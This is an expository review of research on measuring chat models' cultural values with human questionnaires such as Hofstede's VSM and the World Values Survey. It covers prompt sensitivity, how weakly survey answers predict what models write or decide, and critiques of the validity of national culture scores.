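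Researchers also need to test several wordings, including the original. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because one model wouldn't answer the survey's own question about how important God is. This was the noisiest of the ten questions with their wording, but only the fifth noisiest with the original. People have answered only the original wording, so any other makes the comparison with a country less direct. If a scale has no neutral answer, researchers should add a version that has one and report both results.

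The number of repetitions a test needs depends on the settings. In *GYROval*, the typical model gave the same answer in about 99.5% of runs at temperature 0, so 30 runs added very little. Libovický used sampling and needed about 100 runs before his first measure settled, and several hundred for the measure that compares distributions. On a limited budget, testing more wordings and orders is usually more informative than repeating one prompt.

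Researchers should treat each question, not each reply, as one observation when they calculate significance. *GYROval* asked 11 models the same scenarios in English and Russian, which gave 22 comparisons across the two axes. After correction for multiple tests, 11 differences between the languages were significant when every reply counted as independent evidence, but none were when each scenario counted as one observation. A VSM test of five countries with two orders, five wordings and ten runs would produce 12,000 replies from only 24 questions.

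These options give researchers many chances to find the result they expect. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend preregistration, or publishing the prompts, models and measures before running the test. They also suggest that someone try to overturn the result with small changes to the method. Preregistration lets readers see whether the researchers chose a wording before or after they knew what the model would answer, but a test of one preregistered wording still can't show whether the answer would hold under another.

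## Do questionnaire answers predict what a model writes or decides?

In most of the models researchers have tested, questionnaire answers only weakly predict what a model writes or decides. A model given two pieces of advice will usually choose the one it rates higher, but its answers to a general values questionnaire poorly predict the advice it writes itself.

People seldom ask a chat model for a rating from 1 to 5. They ask whether to take a job in another city, how to word a complaint to a landlord or which applicant to interview. If a model's survey answers look American but its advice doesn't, the survey result has little practical importance. The cover-letter test by Khan and colleagues came closer to ordinary use, but the models still gave ratings.

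### From questionnaire to free text

Most researchers who have studied this question use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as benevolence, security, power and self-direction, instead of Hofstede's dimensions. They usually measure these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents read one- or two-sentence descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them. Researchers use the scores to rank the ten values by importance, and can compare that ranking with one from another source.

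Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, gave the 40-item version to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also gave each model 5,144 situations, from everyday quarrels to dilemmas about AI systems. The model rated ready-made replies one at a time, chose between pairs of replies shown in both orders, and wrote a short answer without seeing the replies. Another program judged which values the written answers supported. Across the 14 models with enough data, the median rank correlation between the questionnaire and the written answers was 0.04, which is practically zero.

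This figure probably makes the mismatch look worse than it is. The questionnaire has no items about the situations, and a dilemma about deploying an AI system is likely to prompt talk of safety whatever the writer's priorities. Judging the values in a text is also unreliable. The main scoring program found no values in 47% of the written answers, while another found several in nearly every answer. Three people who labelled 200 answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.4 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Scoring errors tend to push a correlation towards zero.

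In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured models' values without scoring free text. They used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had filled in a values questionnaire and rated how close the replies were to their own thinking. Their answers showed which values each reply appeals to. Song and colleagues then calculated how likely each of eight open-weight models was to write each reply. A model scores high on security if it is likely to write the replies that security-minded people identify with.

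The next table combines the results of the two studies.

| What the researchers compared | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of the questionnaire | 8 | 0.74 (mean) |
| Ratings and choices, same situations | 17 | 0.73 (median) |
| Choices and written answers, same situations | 17 | 0.50 (median) |
| Ratings and written answers, same situations | 17 | 0.43 (median) |
| Questionnaire and likelihood of replies | 8 | 0.31 (mean) |
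| Questionnaire and written answers, unrelated content | 14 | 0.04 (median) |

The correlation falls as the two tasks become less alike. Rating a reply and choosing between two replies both involve judging someone else's text, and they produce similar rankings of values. Writing an answer produces a ranking that matches those less closely, even when the situation is the same.

Each model's correlation is imprecise because it compares only ten values, so it has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. In the study by Song and colleagues, the correlation between the 40-item questionnaire and the likelihood of replies ranged from −0.08 for one Qwen model to 0.72 for another. The questionnaire may therefore be informative about some models, but a researcher can't know which ones without also testing what they write.

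### Ratings, choices and actions

When Chetvergov and colleagues looked at single replies instead of whole profiles, the models were more consistent. The typical model chose the reply it had rated higher about 70% of the time, counting ties as half, and the most consistent, Qwen3.6 27B, did so 86% of the time. They could calculate this for only 17 of the 35 model versions, mainly because versions without assistant training rarely answered in the required format.

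The three tasks can give different results for the same situation. In one involving a divorce, GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, gave its highest rating to a reply about personal growth and a support network. In direct comparisons it preferred a different reply every time. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended finding a divorce lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources. The model did not contradict itself, since a sensible friend might give all of this advice, but a researcher would assign it different values depending on which task they used.

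Two other teams compared stated values with actions. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write everyday scenes for each of 206 WVS questions, with two possible actions that express opposite values. In one scene for the question about the importance of family, a spouse suggests taking in their elderly parents, and the main character either prepares a room or proposes a nearby assisted living facility. The researchers then asked models to rate each action and compared the ratings with the models' answers to the original question.

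Most of the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3. Two Qwen models reached about 0.4, while some of the smaller models had no significant correlation or a negative one. The scenes may partly explain why the correlations were weak. Someone who cares deeply about family could well choose the assisted living facility because the parents need professional care. The models also only rated the actions, so even this test doesn't show what a model does when a user asks for help.

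In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models how much they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or work in Germany. They then had the models choose between two actions, one in line with the value and one against it. They report an alignment rate of 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, the highest of the seven, and 0.18 for GPT-3.5.

GPT-4o-mini's action conflicted with its stated value in only 15% of the 7,392 combinations of setting and value. The alignment rate is much lower than the resulting 85% agreement because it is an F1 score. As the researchers coded the data, F1 leaves out every case in which the model endorsed a value and chose the matching action, and those cases are the large majority. But the 85% figure overstates the link between values and actions. GPT-4o-mini endorsed most values and chose most of the actions that express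 them, so even unrelated answers in the same proportions would have matched about 70% of the time. The link is therefore stronger than the alignment rate suggests, but far from perfect.

The 12 countries in the study include Germany and the United States but not China, Japan or Spain. GPT-4o-mini's alignment rate was 0.67 for the United States and 0.56 for Germany, while Claude Sonnet 4's rates were 0.46 and 0.50. Several models had lower rates for African and Asian countries than for Western ones. A survey that names a country may therefore predict a model's choices less well for some countries than for others.

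### Generous wizards and mean ones

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, tested how models give away imaginary money. They told models to play 60 characters from J. R. R. Tolkien's stories, such as Gandalf. After a short chat about a topic such as chess or grammar, each character filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire. In a separate task, the character met beggars and decided how many coins, from 0 to 10, to give each one.

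In the more consistent models, characters who scored higher for benevolence on the questionnaire tended to give more, and characters who valued power and achievement tended to give less. But the correlations were small, and even the highest, for benevolence in Mixtral, was below 0.3.

The correlation between the values and donations of Mixtral's characters was just under 0.3, and Mixtral's answers were too unstable for it to be much higher. When the topic of the preceding chat changed, the characters' ranking on a value had an average correlation of only 0.43 with their earlier ranking. For donations, the figure was 0.31. Two measures this noisy can't be expected to correlate above roughly √(0.43 × 0.31), or 0.37. This limit isn't exact, because the researchers compared values and donations after chats on the same topic. The characters' values and donations may have matched fairly well at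 any one moment, but both shifted when the topic changed.

The experiment also compares characters the model plays, so it doesn't show whether a model's default answers predict its default behavior. It is more relevant to country prompts, which also give the model a role, such as a Japanese person.

Song and colleagues found stronger evidence that giving a model a role can change its questionnaire answers without changing its advice. They told seven models to take on a gender, an age, a political leaning or a level of education, and compared the shifts in the models' values with the real differences between these groups in the European Social Survey. In the table, 1 means that the model's shifts matched the direction of the real differences exactly, 0 means that the two were unrelated, and −1 means that they were opposite.

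| Role | Questionnaire | Likelihood of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Without a degree | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| With a degree | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | −0.03 |

The models' questionnaire answers reflected what young, old, left-wing and right-wing people tend to value, but their likely replies to users hardly did. In the second column, the signs are opposite for men and women and for left and right. This would happen if any assigned role pushed the replies in much the same direction, and that direction happened to suit one group in each pair.

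The roles did not include nationality, so a country prompt might work better. But until someone tests this, a model's success in answering the WVS "as a German" is weak evidence that it would advise a German user or write a letter in a German's name in a recognisably German way.

### Dilemmas instead of survey questions

If survey questions invite stock answers, a concrete decision may reveal more. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned the ten topics of the Inglehart-Welzel map into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law. For example, they described a company that plans to replace religious holidays with elective ones and asked whether the model supported or opposed the plan, instead of asking how important religion is. They recorded the probabilities of the two answers, so the model could not decline to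 choose.

The researchers tested small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with three or four billion parameters. On direct survey questions, all three landed in the secular, self-expressive part of the cultural map, near Western countries. Some of their answers looked evasive. Llama declined to answer 10% of the questions when told to play a person from a particular country, and 30% when also given a detailed profile of that country. About 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10.

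With the dilemmas, the three models leaned further towards secular and self-expression values than in the survey. Both methods therefore show a lean in the same general direction, and evasive answers may have made it look smaller in the survey. But the dilemmas are open to interpretation too. For example, an employee from a religious minority might welcome elective holidays for religious reasons.

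Dang and colleagues also edited the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. They gave a model the same dilemma with the secular choice and then with the traditional one, and recorded the difference between the activations. Averaging this difference over many dilemmas gave a "direction" for secular values. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model processed new dilemmas could shift its choices without retraining. The choices shifted much more easily in some models than in others.

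The researchers derived the direction from half of the dilemmas and tested it on the other half, so choices in different situations must have something in common inside the model. But pushing a model towards one pole of an axis also moved it along the other axis, much as the two sets of values are correlated in people. A developer would therefore find it hard to make a model more traditional without also changing its views on self-expression.

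### Chinese and English outside the surveys

In *LLM-GLOBE*, an early attempt to judge models' values from longer answers, Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave four Chinese and four American models rating questions and open-ended tasks. A "jury" of language models scored the open-ended answers. The researchers used the nine dimensions of the GLOBE project, which had surveyed 17,370 people in 62 societies on matters such as assertiveness, gender equality and loyalty to family. They reported similarities as well as differences between the Chinese and American models, and considered open-ended tasks the more promising method.

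A jury of chat models can score thousands of texts, and it reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but it can't remove a bias that all the models share. If most chat models lean towards the same values, they may score an answer with those values as neutral. The scoring programs in *STONIC* also disagreed with each other, which is another reason for caution.

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave tests from cultural psychology to OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE in both Chinese and English. Some of the tests concern social orientation, or whether people see themselves mainly as individuals or as members of a group. Others concern thinking style. Analytic thinkers tend to explain someone's behaviour by character, and holistic thinkers by circumstances. The models' answers were more group-minded and holistic in Chinese than in English.

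Lu and colleagues also asked GPT for advertising advice. It was more likely to recommend a group-minded message when they asked in Chinese. MIT Sloan, the business school where Lu works, describes an example involving insurance slogans. Asking for such advice is closer to ordinary use than anything in the VSM. A company that asked for the same advice in two languages could get two different campaigns.

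In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) doubt that the result is general. They point out that the original tests had only 4 to 12 items per task and covered two models. They wrote 30 to 60 items per language for each of four similar tests and gave them to eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and a newer ERNIE. None of the four tests showed an overall effect of language. GPT-4.1 gave significantly different answers in the two languages on two tests, and ERNIE on one. In an extra test with pictures, only ERNIE's answers depended on the language, as they had in the original study.

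Sun and Wang could not replicate the study exactly because Lu and colleagues had not released their items. Unlike Lu and colleagues, they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages in the test about explaining behaviour. Naming a nationality can outweigh the effect of language, so this instruction may have removed the difference they were looking for. They also didn't repeat the advertising test. Their results give good reason to doubt that all models become more "Chinese" when answering in Chinese, but don't refute the finding for the two models that Lu and colleagues tested.

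The survey results disagree in a similar way. Lu and colleagues found that switching to Chinese reduced individualism, while Luther and Brown found this in some models and the opposite in others. The effect of using Chinese depends on the model and the task, with or without a questionnaire.

### The wrong test, or nothing single to measure?

The weak link between questionnaire answers and behaviour has two possible explanations. Either models have general values that the questionnaires fail to measure, or a model has no single set of values that governs all its answers.

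Song and colleagues have evidence for the first explanation. They asked models which value each questionnaire item was meant to measure, and the models usually recognised it. Their accuracy averaged about 0.7 out of 1, compared with 0.09 for the replies to real requests. A model that recognises an item about helping others can consistently give the answer expected of a helpful assistant. When the researchers rewrote the items to hide their purpose, answers about the same personality trait became much less consistent. The effect on answers about values was weaker and not statistically significant.

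If a model generally favoured security, it should be likely to write security-minded replies in many different situations. But the values attached to the replies explained no more of the variation in their likelihood than random labels did. This is evidence against such general preferences, but the likelihood of an exact reply also depends on its length and style, which may have hidden the influence of values.

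Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that models have values of their own. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and converted the answers to Schwartz's ten values. The models clustered together, and most were further from the people of the most similar country than any two countries were from each other. Many also varied less than the people of any country, which is unsurprising when comparing one model's repeated answers with those of a whole population. The clustering might just mean that developers train models to answer surveys in similar ways.

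A model's values are not mere noise, so the strongest version of the second explanation is wrong. In tests by Kovač and colleagues, Mixtral with no role to play ranked the ten values in nearly the same order after chats on different topics, with a correlation of 0.84. Chetvergov and colleagues found that models also strongly preferred their own written answers to the ready-made ones, although the models may have been responding to a familiar style instead of familiar values. The evidence best fits a more modest version of the explanation, in which models have fairly stable habits within one kind of task, such as filling in questionnaires, and these habits carry over only partly to other kinds.

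People's survey answers don't fully predict their choices either. Dang and colleagues gave 65 Vietnamese people both the direct survey questions and the matching dilemmas. The survey answers significantly predicted the choices on only six of the ten topics, though a larger sample might have shown weaker links on the others. Among the people who rated the replies to real requests, questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with. But the values attached to the replies explained only 8% of the variation in their average ratings, compared with 2% for random labels.

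A weak link between people's questionnaire answers and their decisions doesn't prove that they lack values, because circumstances differ and a single decision is a noisy measure. Noise could also explain a weak link in a model, but researchers can test this by repeating the same questions and requests for advice hundreds of times, varying the wording, and averaging the results. If the model's questionnaire answers and advice still disagreed, noise would not explain the difference.

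## Can a questionnaire capture a national culture at all?

A questionnaire can show how the average answers of two populations differ, but not that the people of either country share a culture. The current version of Hofstede's questionnaire doesn't measure even those differences reliably. These problems also affect every comparison between a chat model and a country, because the comparison requires a reliable measure of the country's values.

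### One company's staff

In 2002 the management scholar Brendan McSweeney published a well-known attack on Hofstede's method, subtitled "A triumph of faith – a failure of analysis". One of his main objections was that Hofstede had inferred national cultures from the staff of a single company, IBM. People who worked for an American computer company in Madrid around 1970, for example, were not very typical of Spaniards.

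Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, replied that he had measured differences between nations, which requires samples that are alike but need not be typical. If IBM's employees are more individualist than their compatriots by the same amount everywhere, the measured gap between Spain and Germany will still be right. But that amount may vary between countries, because a job at IBM could have been an ordinary choice in one and an unconventional choice in another. Matching people by occupation doesn't reveal this.

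While teaching at a business school in Lausanne from 1971 to 1973, Hofstede gave some of the IBM questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries, none of whom worked for IBM, and found the same major differences between countries. His 1980 book listed about 90 significant correlations between his country scores and other data, such as income inequality and spending on development aid. By 2001 there were more than 400. Hofstede called these correlations independent, but many national statistics vary with a country's wealth, so they amount to fewer than 400 separate confirmations.

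Hofstede wrote that later surveys repeating the IBM questions usually confirmed most of the dimensions, but he conceded that "different replications confirm different dimensions". He also agreed that nations are not the best units for studying culture, but defended using them because they are usually the only units available and "better than nothing".

McSweeney (2010), in *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis*, re-examined a case study that Hofstede had used in several publications to show that the scores predict events, and found that it had no predictive power. This is a reason to be cautious about explaining a particular event by a country's score, although one failed example doesn't invalidate hundreds of correlations.

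### Four questions that don't agree

Each VSM score combines four questions on the assumption that they measure the same thing. Researchers check this with Cronbach's alpha, which here depends on how closely the answers rise and fall together from country to country. For four questions with an average correlation of *r*, alpha is 4*r*/(1 + 3*r*). It is 1 if the questions agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated on average, and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions. The usual minimum acceptable value is 0.70, which requires an average correlation of 0.37.

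Gerlach and Eriksson calculated alpha for three dimensions of the 2013 version from the answers of 22,863 people in 57 countries. They also compared the country scores from those answers with the published ones.

| Dimension | Alpha, all respondents | Alpha, female students aged 18–28 | Correlation with published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.34 | 0.17 |
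| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The average correlation among the four individualism questions was only about 0.01. For the power distance questions it was about −0.12, so a country that scored high on one question tended to score slightly lower on the others.

The 1994 version also produced poor alphas, in a study of 23 countries. In response, Hofstede suggested that the samples were badly matched, and argued that the scale must be reliable because the country scores were known to be valid. Neither argument holds for the 2013 version. The female students were a much more uniform group, but their alphas were still far below 0.70. The evidence for validity applies to the old scores, and most of the questions have changed since. Of the four current power distance questions, only the one about having two bosses resembles an original, and it was also the only one that correlated substantially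 with the published scores (0.54).

The original scales had high alphas, 0.84 for power distance and 0.77 for individualism. But Hofstede selected the questions from a longer IBM survey after the answers were in, and choosing questions whose answers correlate tends to produce a high alpha in the same data.

Four-fifths of the respondents in the 57 countries were students, who may know little about bosses. Gerlach and Eriksson therefore checked whether their samples showed national differences of another kind. Country averages for how much people value autonomy correlated at 0.65 with those from the World Values Survey, so the samples were not too unusual to reflect their countries. Experienced employees might still give more consistent answers about power distance.

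Two other dimensions, uncertainty avoidance and masculinity, failed to replicate in *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (2021). For that paper, Minkov, who had worked with Hofstede on the sixth dimension, and Anneli Kaasa used data on work goals and stress from over 50,000 people in 47 countries. Long-term orientation is the only one of the six dimensions that neither study tested.

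*A comparative evaluation of seven instruments for measuring values* (Taras, Steel and Stackhouse, 2023) compared the VSM with six alternatives, using 12,462 respondents. It found several deficiencies in the VSM, while three of the alternatives showed good reliability and validity. However, it tested how well the questionnaires measure individuals' values, a use that Hofstede's side has always rejected for the VSM. The results from 57 countries are more damaging because they apply to the VSM's intended use.

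### Scores from around 1970

Most of the published scores for the United States, Germany, Japan and Spain come from people who filled in a questionnaire more than 50 years ago. Hofstede defended the scores by saying that the dimensions have centuries-old roots and that he had kept only data that stayed stable across two rounds of the IBM survey.

van Hoorn and Maseland (2021), in *Are Scores on Hofstede's Dimensions of National Culture Stable over Time?*, partly support him. With colleagues, they used the World Values Survey to rebuild the dimensions for two generations. The later generation scored higher on individualism and indulgence and lower on power distance, but the countries' positions relative to one another changed little. A meta-analysis that Gerlach and Eriksson discuss found that newer studies of individualism and power distance still matched the old scores fairly well, though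 the match had weakened over time. Studies that failed to reproduce Hofstede's results may also have been harder to publish, which would make the match look better than it is.

This is another reason to compare chat models on the differences between countries rather than on each country's score. A model that accurately described today's Japanese and Americans as more individualist than their grandparents would appear wrong about both countries, although the gap it showed between them might be right.

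### Country averages and individual people

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of treating a country's average as a trait of each resident. The reverse mistake is to assume that a pattern among individuals also holds among countries. For example, people with more free time may be happier than their neighbours even if the countries with the most free time are not the happiest.

*Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (McSweeney, 2013) describes the widespread misuse of national scores in research, teaching and training, and gives several estimates of how little nationality reveals about a person. Hofstede himself calculated that nationality accounted for 4.2% of the variation in individuals' answers. A recalculation of his data put the share at about 2 to 4%, and a review of research on individualism put it at 1.2%.

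If answers roughly follow a bell curve, Hofstede's figure means that for two countries an average distance apart, a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring country will score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

National averages can be meaningful even when nationality explains only a small share of the variation in individual answers, because individual differences largely cancel out in a big sample. If nationality explains 4.2%, only about 2% of the variation between the countries' averages would be due to chance with 1,000 people per country, compared with 31% with 50 people, the number the VSM manual recommends. But even a precise national average can predict very little about the person typing a question into ChatGPT.

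Tests of chat models risk confusing countries with individuals in two ways. A developer who adapts advice to a Japanese user on the basis of Japan's scores commits the ecological fallacy. A researcher who calculates six dimension scores from one model's answers and places the model among countries makes the opposite mistake, treating a single respondent as a country.

### Compared with whom?

People usually rate themselves by local standards. Someone who leaves the office at seven may feel devoted to home life if their colleagues stay until nine, and neglectful if their colleagues leave at five. The psychologist Steven Heine and colleagues described this problem, the reference-group effect, in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002).

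Experts on East Asia and North America agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but people's ratings of their own traits and attitudes didn't show this difference. When Heine and colleagues told Japanese and North American respondents which group to compare themselves with, the expected differences grew. They also found larger differences between people of different cultural backgrounds living in the same country, who shared a standard of comparison, than between people in different countries. A survey can therefore hide a real difference between countries because respondents compare themselves with others in their own country.

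A chat model that answers a question about "the average Japanese" describes a group from outside, as the experts do, and probably in comparison with other groups. If it reports a bigger gap between Japanese and Americans than a survey does, the model may be exaggerating the gap, or the survey may be understating it. The published scores alone aren't enough to tell which, and neither is agreement among experts, since experts can share a stereotype.

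Nations also differ in how readily people choose the ends of a scale. The VSM's subtractions cancel a general preference for high or low numbers, but not this tendency. Suppose people in one country give home life an average of 1.5 and job security 2.5. People in another country have the same preferences but answer half as far from the midpoint, so their averages are 2.25 and 2.75. The difference between the two questions then adds 35 points to the first country's individualism score but only 17.5 to the second's.

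Translation can change what a survey question asks. The World Values Survey's item on casual sex refers to frequently changing partners in German and to sex outside marriage in Arabic. A German who sees nothing wrong with a single casual encounter may still disapprove of frequently changing partners, and only the Arabic wording covers an unmarried couple in a lasting relationship. A gap between Germany and Egypt on this question therefore mixes a difference in attitudes with a difference in subject. *LLMs and Cultural Values* mentions that some surveys also leave out taboo questions in certain countries, so data can be missing on the subjects where countries may differ most.

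Hofstede's managers in Lausanne all answered in English, and the major differences between nations still appeared, so translation can't have created those differences. But that result doesn't show whether the volunteers' translations of the 2013 questionnaire are reliable.

### Ten models and 50,116 people

One way to avoid national averages is to compare a model's answers with each respondent's separately. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) does this with the European Social Survey, which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel answered in 2023 and 2024. The researchers put 47 questions on values and opinions to ten models or model settings, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4. They asked each question 20 times in English, used the most common answer, and left out any question that at least one model always declined to answer.

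Every respondent then received an alignment score for each model. On a five-point question, the score started at 1 and fell by 0.2 for each step between the person's answer and the model's. The average score ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 and Mistral Medium 3.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7.

These averages favour models that choose answers near the middle of the scale. Under the printed formula, a model that always chose 3 out of 5 would score at least 0.6 with everyone, because no answer is more than two steps from 3. The paper describes Mistral Large and Claude Opus as leaning towards the middle, though it names Opus 4.6 in some places and 4.7 in others. These three models have the highest averages. Wightman and colleagues found that some groups' habit of choosing extreme answers could not explain the main differences between groups, although it may have contributed to them.

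The models' answers were closer to those of people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs, and further from those of religious people. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. People who found it easiest to live on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who found it hardest. The gap between men and women was under 0.01. The largest gap was between countries. Swedes scored 0.090 higher than Bulgarians, which is still less than half a step per question on a five-point scale.

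A person's country alone explained 7% of the variation in alignment with Mistral Large, 28% with Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% with the other models. Country explained at least as much as 15 personal characteristics combined, including age, education, income and religion. Country and these characteristics together explained 28% to 43%, so most of the variation among individuals remained unexplained for every model.

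The researchers also reweighted the data to give every country roughly the same mix of people. The differences between countries barely shrank. This is good evidence that nationality is more than a stand-in for education or income, and it is a challenge for critics who want to abandon nations altogether.

Country explains much more here than in the estimates of 1 to 4%, but the figures measure different things. The Ghent score averages a person's answers to dozens of questions, which removes much of the noise in any single answer. The questions also cover subjects such as European integration and gay rights, where national politics and media strongly influence people's answers. When Wightman and colleagues used only 21 questions about personal values, the share that country explained fell sharply for most models.

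The survey included 2,420 people in Germany and 1,844 in Spain, but didn't cover China, Japan or the United States. The paper shows the German and Spanish results only in charts. Its text says only that people in Scandinavia and central Europe were closest to the models and people in some Balkan and Baltic countries were furthest away. For Germany and Spain, the findings on education and religion suggest that a model close to the national average is closer to secular graduates than to many other people there.

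### What is an answer about "the average Japanese"?

If ChatGPT says that time for home life is very important to the average Japanese person, the answer could reflect ChatGPT's own values, a belief about Japanese people, recall of Hofstede's published scores, or a stereotype. All four can produce the same number on one question, so to tell them apart a researcher has to find questions where they produce different numbers.

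| If the answer is mainly | The model should |
|---|---|
| its own value | give much the same answer for every nation, and act on it in tasks that mention no nation |
| a belief about Japanese people | predict the results of new surveys, including surprising ones, and how widely people's answers spread |
| a recollection of published scores | follow those scores even where people's answers to the questions don't |
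| a stereotype | follow Japan's reputation where both surveys and published scores contradict it |

When people in about 50 countries filled in the VSM, their scores barely correlated with Hofstede's published ones. *LLMs and Cultural Values* asked ten models in English to answer as people of 11 countries, and their scores matched his much more closely, with average correlations above 0.6 for individualism, power distance and indulgence. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the sets of countries differ and most of the human respondents were students. But since the models reproduced Hofstede's scores better than people did, their answers probably don't reflect how people fill in his questionnaire. They seem instead to reflect ideas about what an individualist country, for example, is supposed to be like.

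Memorization of the published scores doesn't explain the results well either. All six scores appear side by side in the same tables, so a model that had memorized them should do about equally well on every dimension, but the same models did much worse on masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. Countries' reputations explain this unevenness better, since many people would guess that Americans are individualists but few would guess that Japan scores 95 on masculinity.

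In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (2024), Julia Kharchenko and colleagues asked five models for advice on behalf of people from different countries and compared the advice with those countries' Hofstede scores. The advice varied with nationality and language but often didn't match the scores. All five models' advice favoured long-term orientation, even for countries that score low on it. A model might be able to give a country's score correctly without using it in advice, so researchers should also ask for the score directly.

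The question about home life would make a sharper test. The formula counts it towards individualism, but when people answered it, the country averages had a correlation of −0.20 with published individualism, which is indistinguishable from zero. If a researcher asked a model about home life in the same 51 countries, a correlation near zero would suggest that its answers reflect something of how people answer, while a strong positive one would suggest that they reflect the theory or the countries' reputations.

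The researcher could use Japan's individualism score to separate these last two. At 46, it is close to Spain's 51 and far above China's 20, but the popular stereotype of East Asia groups Japan with China. A model that reproduces the scores should place Japan near Spain, while one that follows the stereotype should place it near China.

A model that describes a population accurately should also reproduce which answers go together. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared models with respondents to the World Values Survey, after either giving the models a role or training them further on data about particular groups. The extra training brought the overall distribution of answers closer to people's, while the roles did slightly better on the correlations between questions. Neither method reproduced the human correlations, so a model can match a nation's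 average answers without combining them the way real people do.

The model's answer is least likely to express a value of its own, since the prompt is about the average Japanese person and naming a different country often changes the reply. Hofstede said researchers should drop constructs such as values and dimensions once they stop helping to explain and predict behaviour. By that standard, questionnaire scores are a poor guide to a model's values, because they only weakly predict what most models write.

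### A respondent with no nationality, age or occupation

If matched samples, such as German and Japanese nurses of the same age, answer the VSM differently, nationality is a plausible explanation because each group grew up, went to school and works for bosses in its own country.

A model has none of this behind its answers. A researcher can tell it to be a 35-year-old nurse from Osaka, but the description is only more text for the model to respond to. Imaginary samples like Zhong and colleagues' match exactly, but matching is useful only when the respondents have lives that could otherwise differ. The model also has no colleagues to compare itself with, so it is unclear what standard it applies when it calls something "very important". *Large language models and surveys*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warns that such results can be brittle if a survey isn't a valid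 way to measure a model.

A researcher can change the respondent's nationality in a prompt and keep everything else the same, which is impossible in a survey of people. To learn whether Japanese and German people differ in the same way as ChatGPT's answers, researchers need data from the people themselves.
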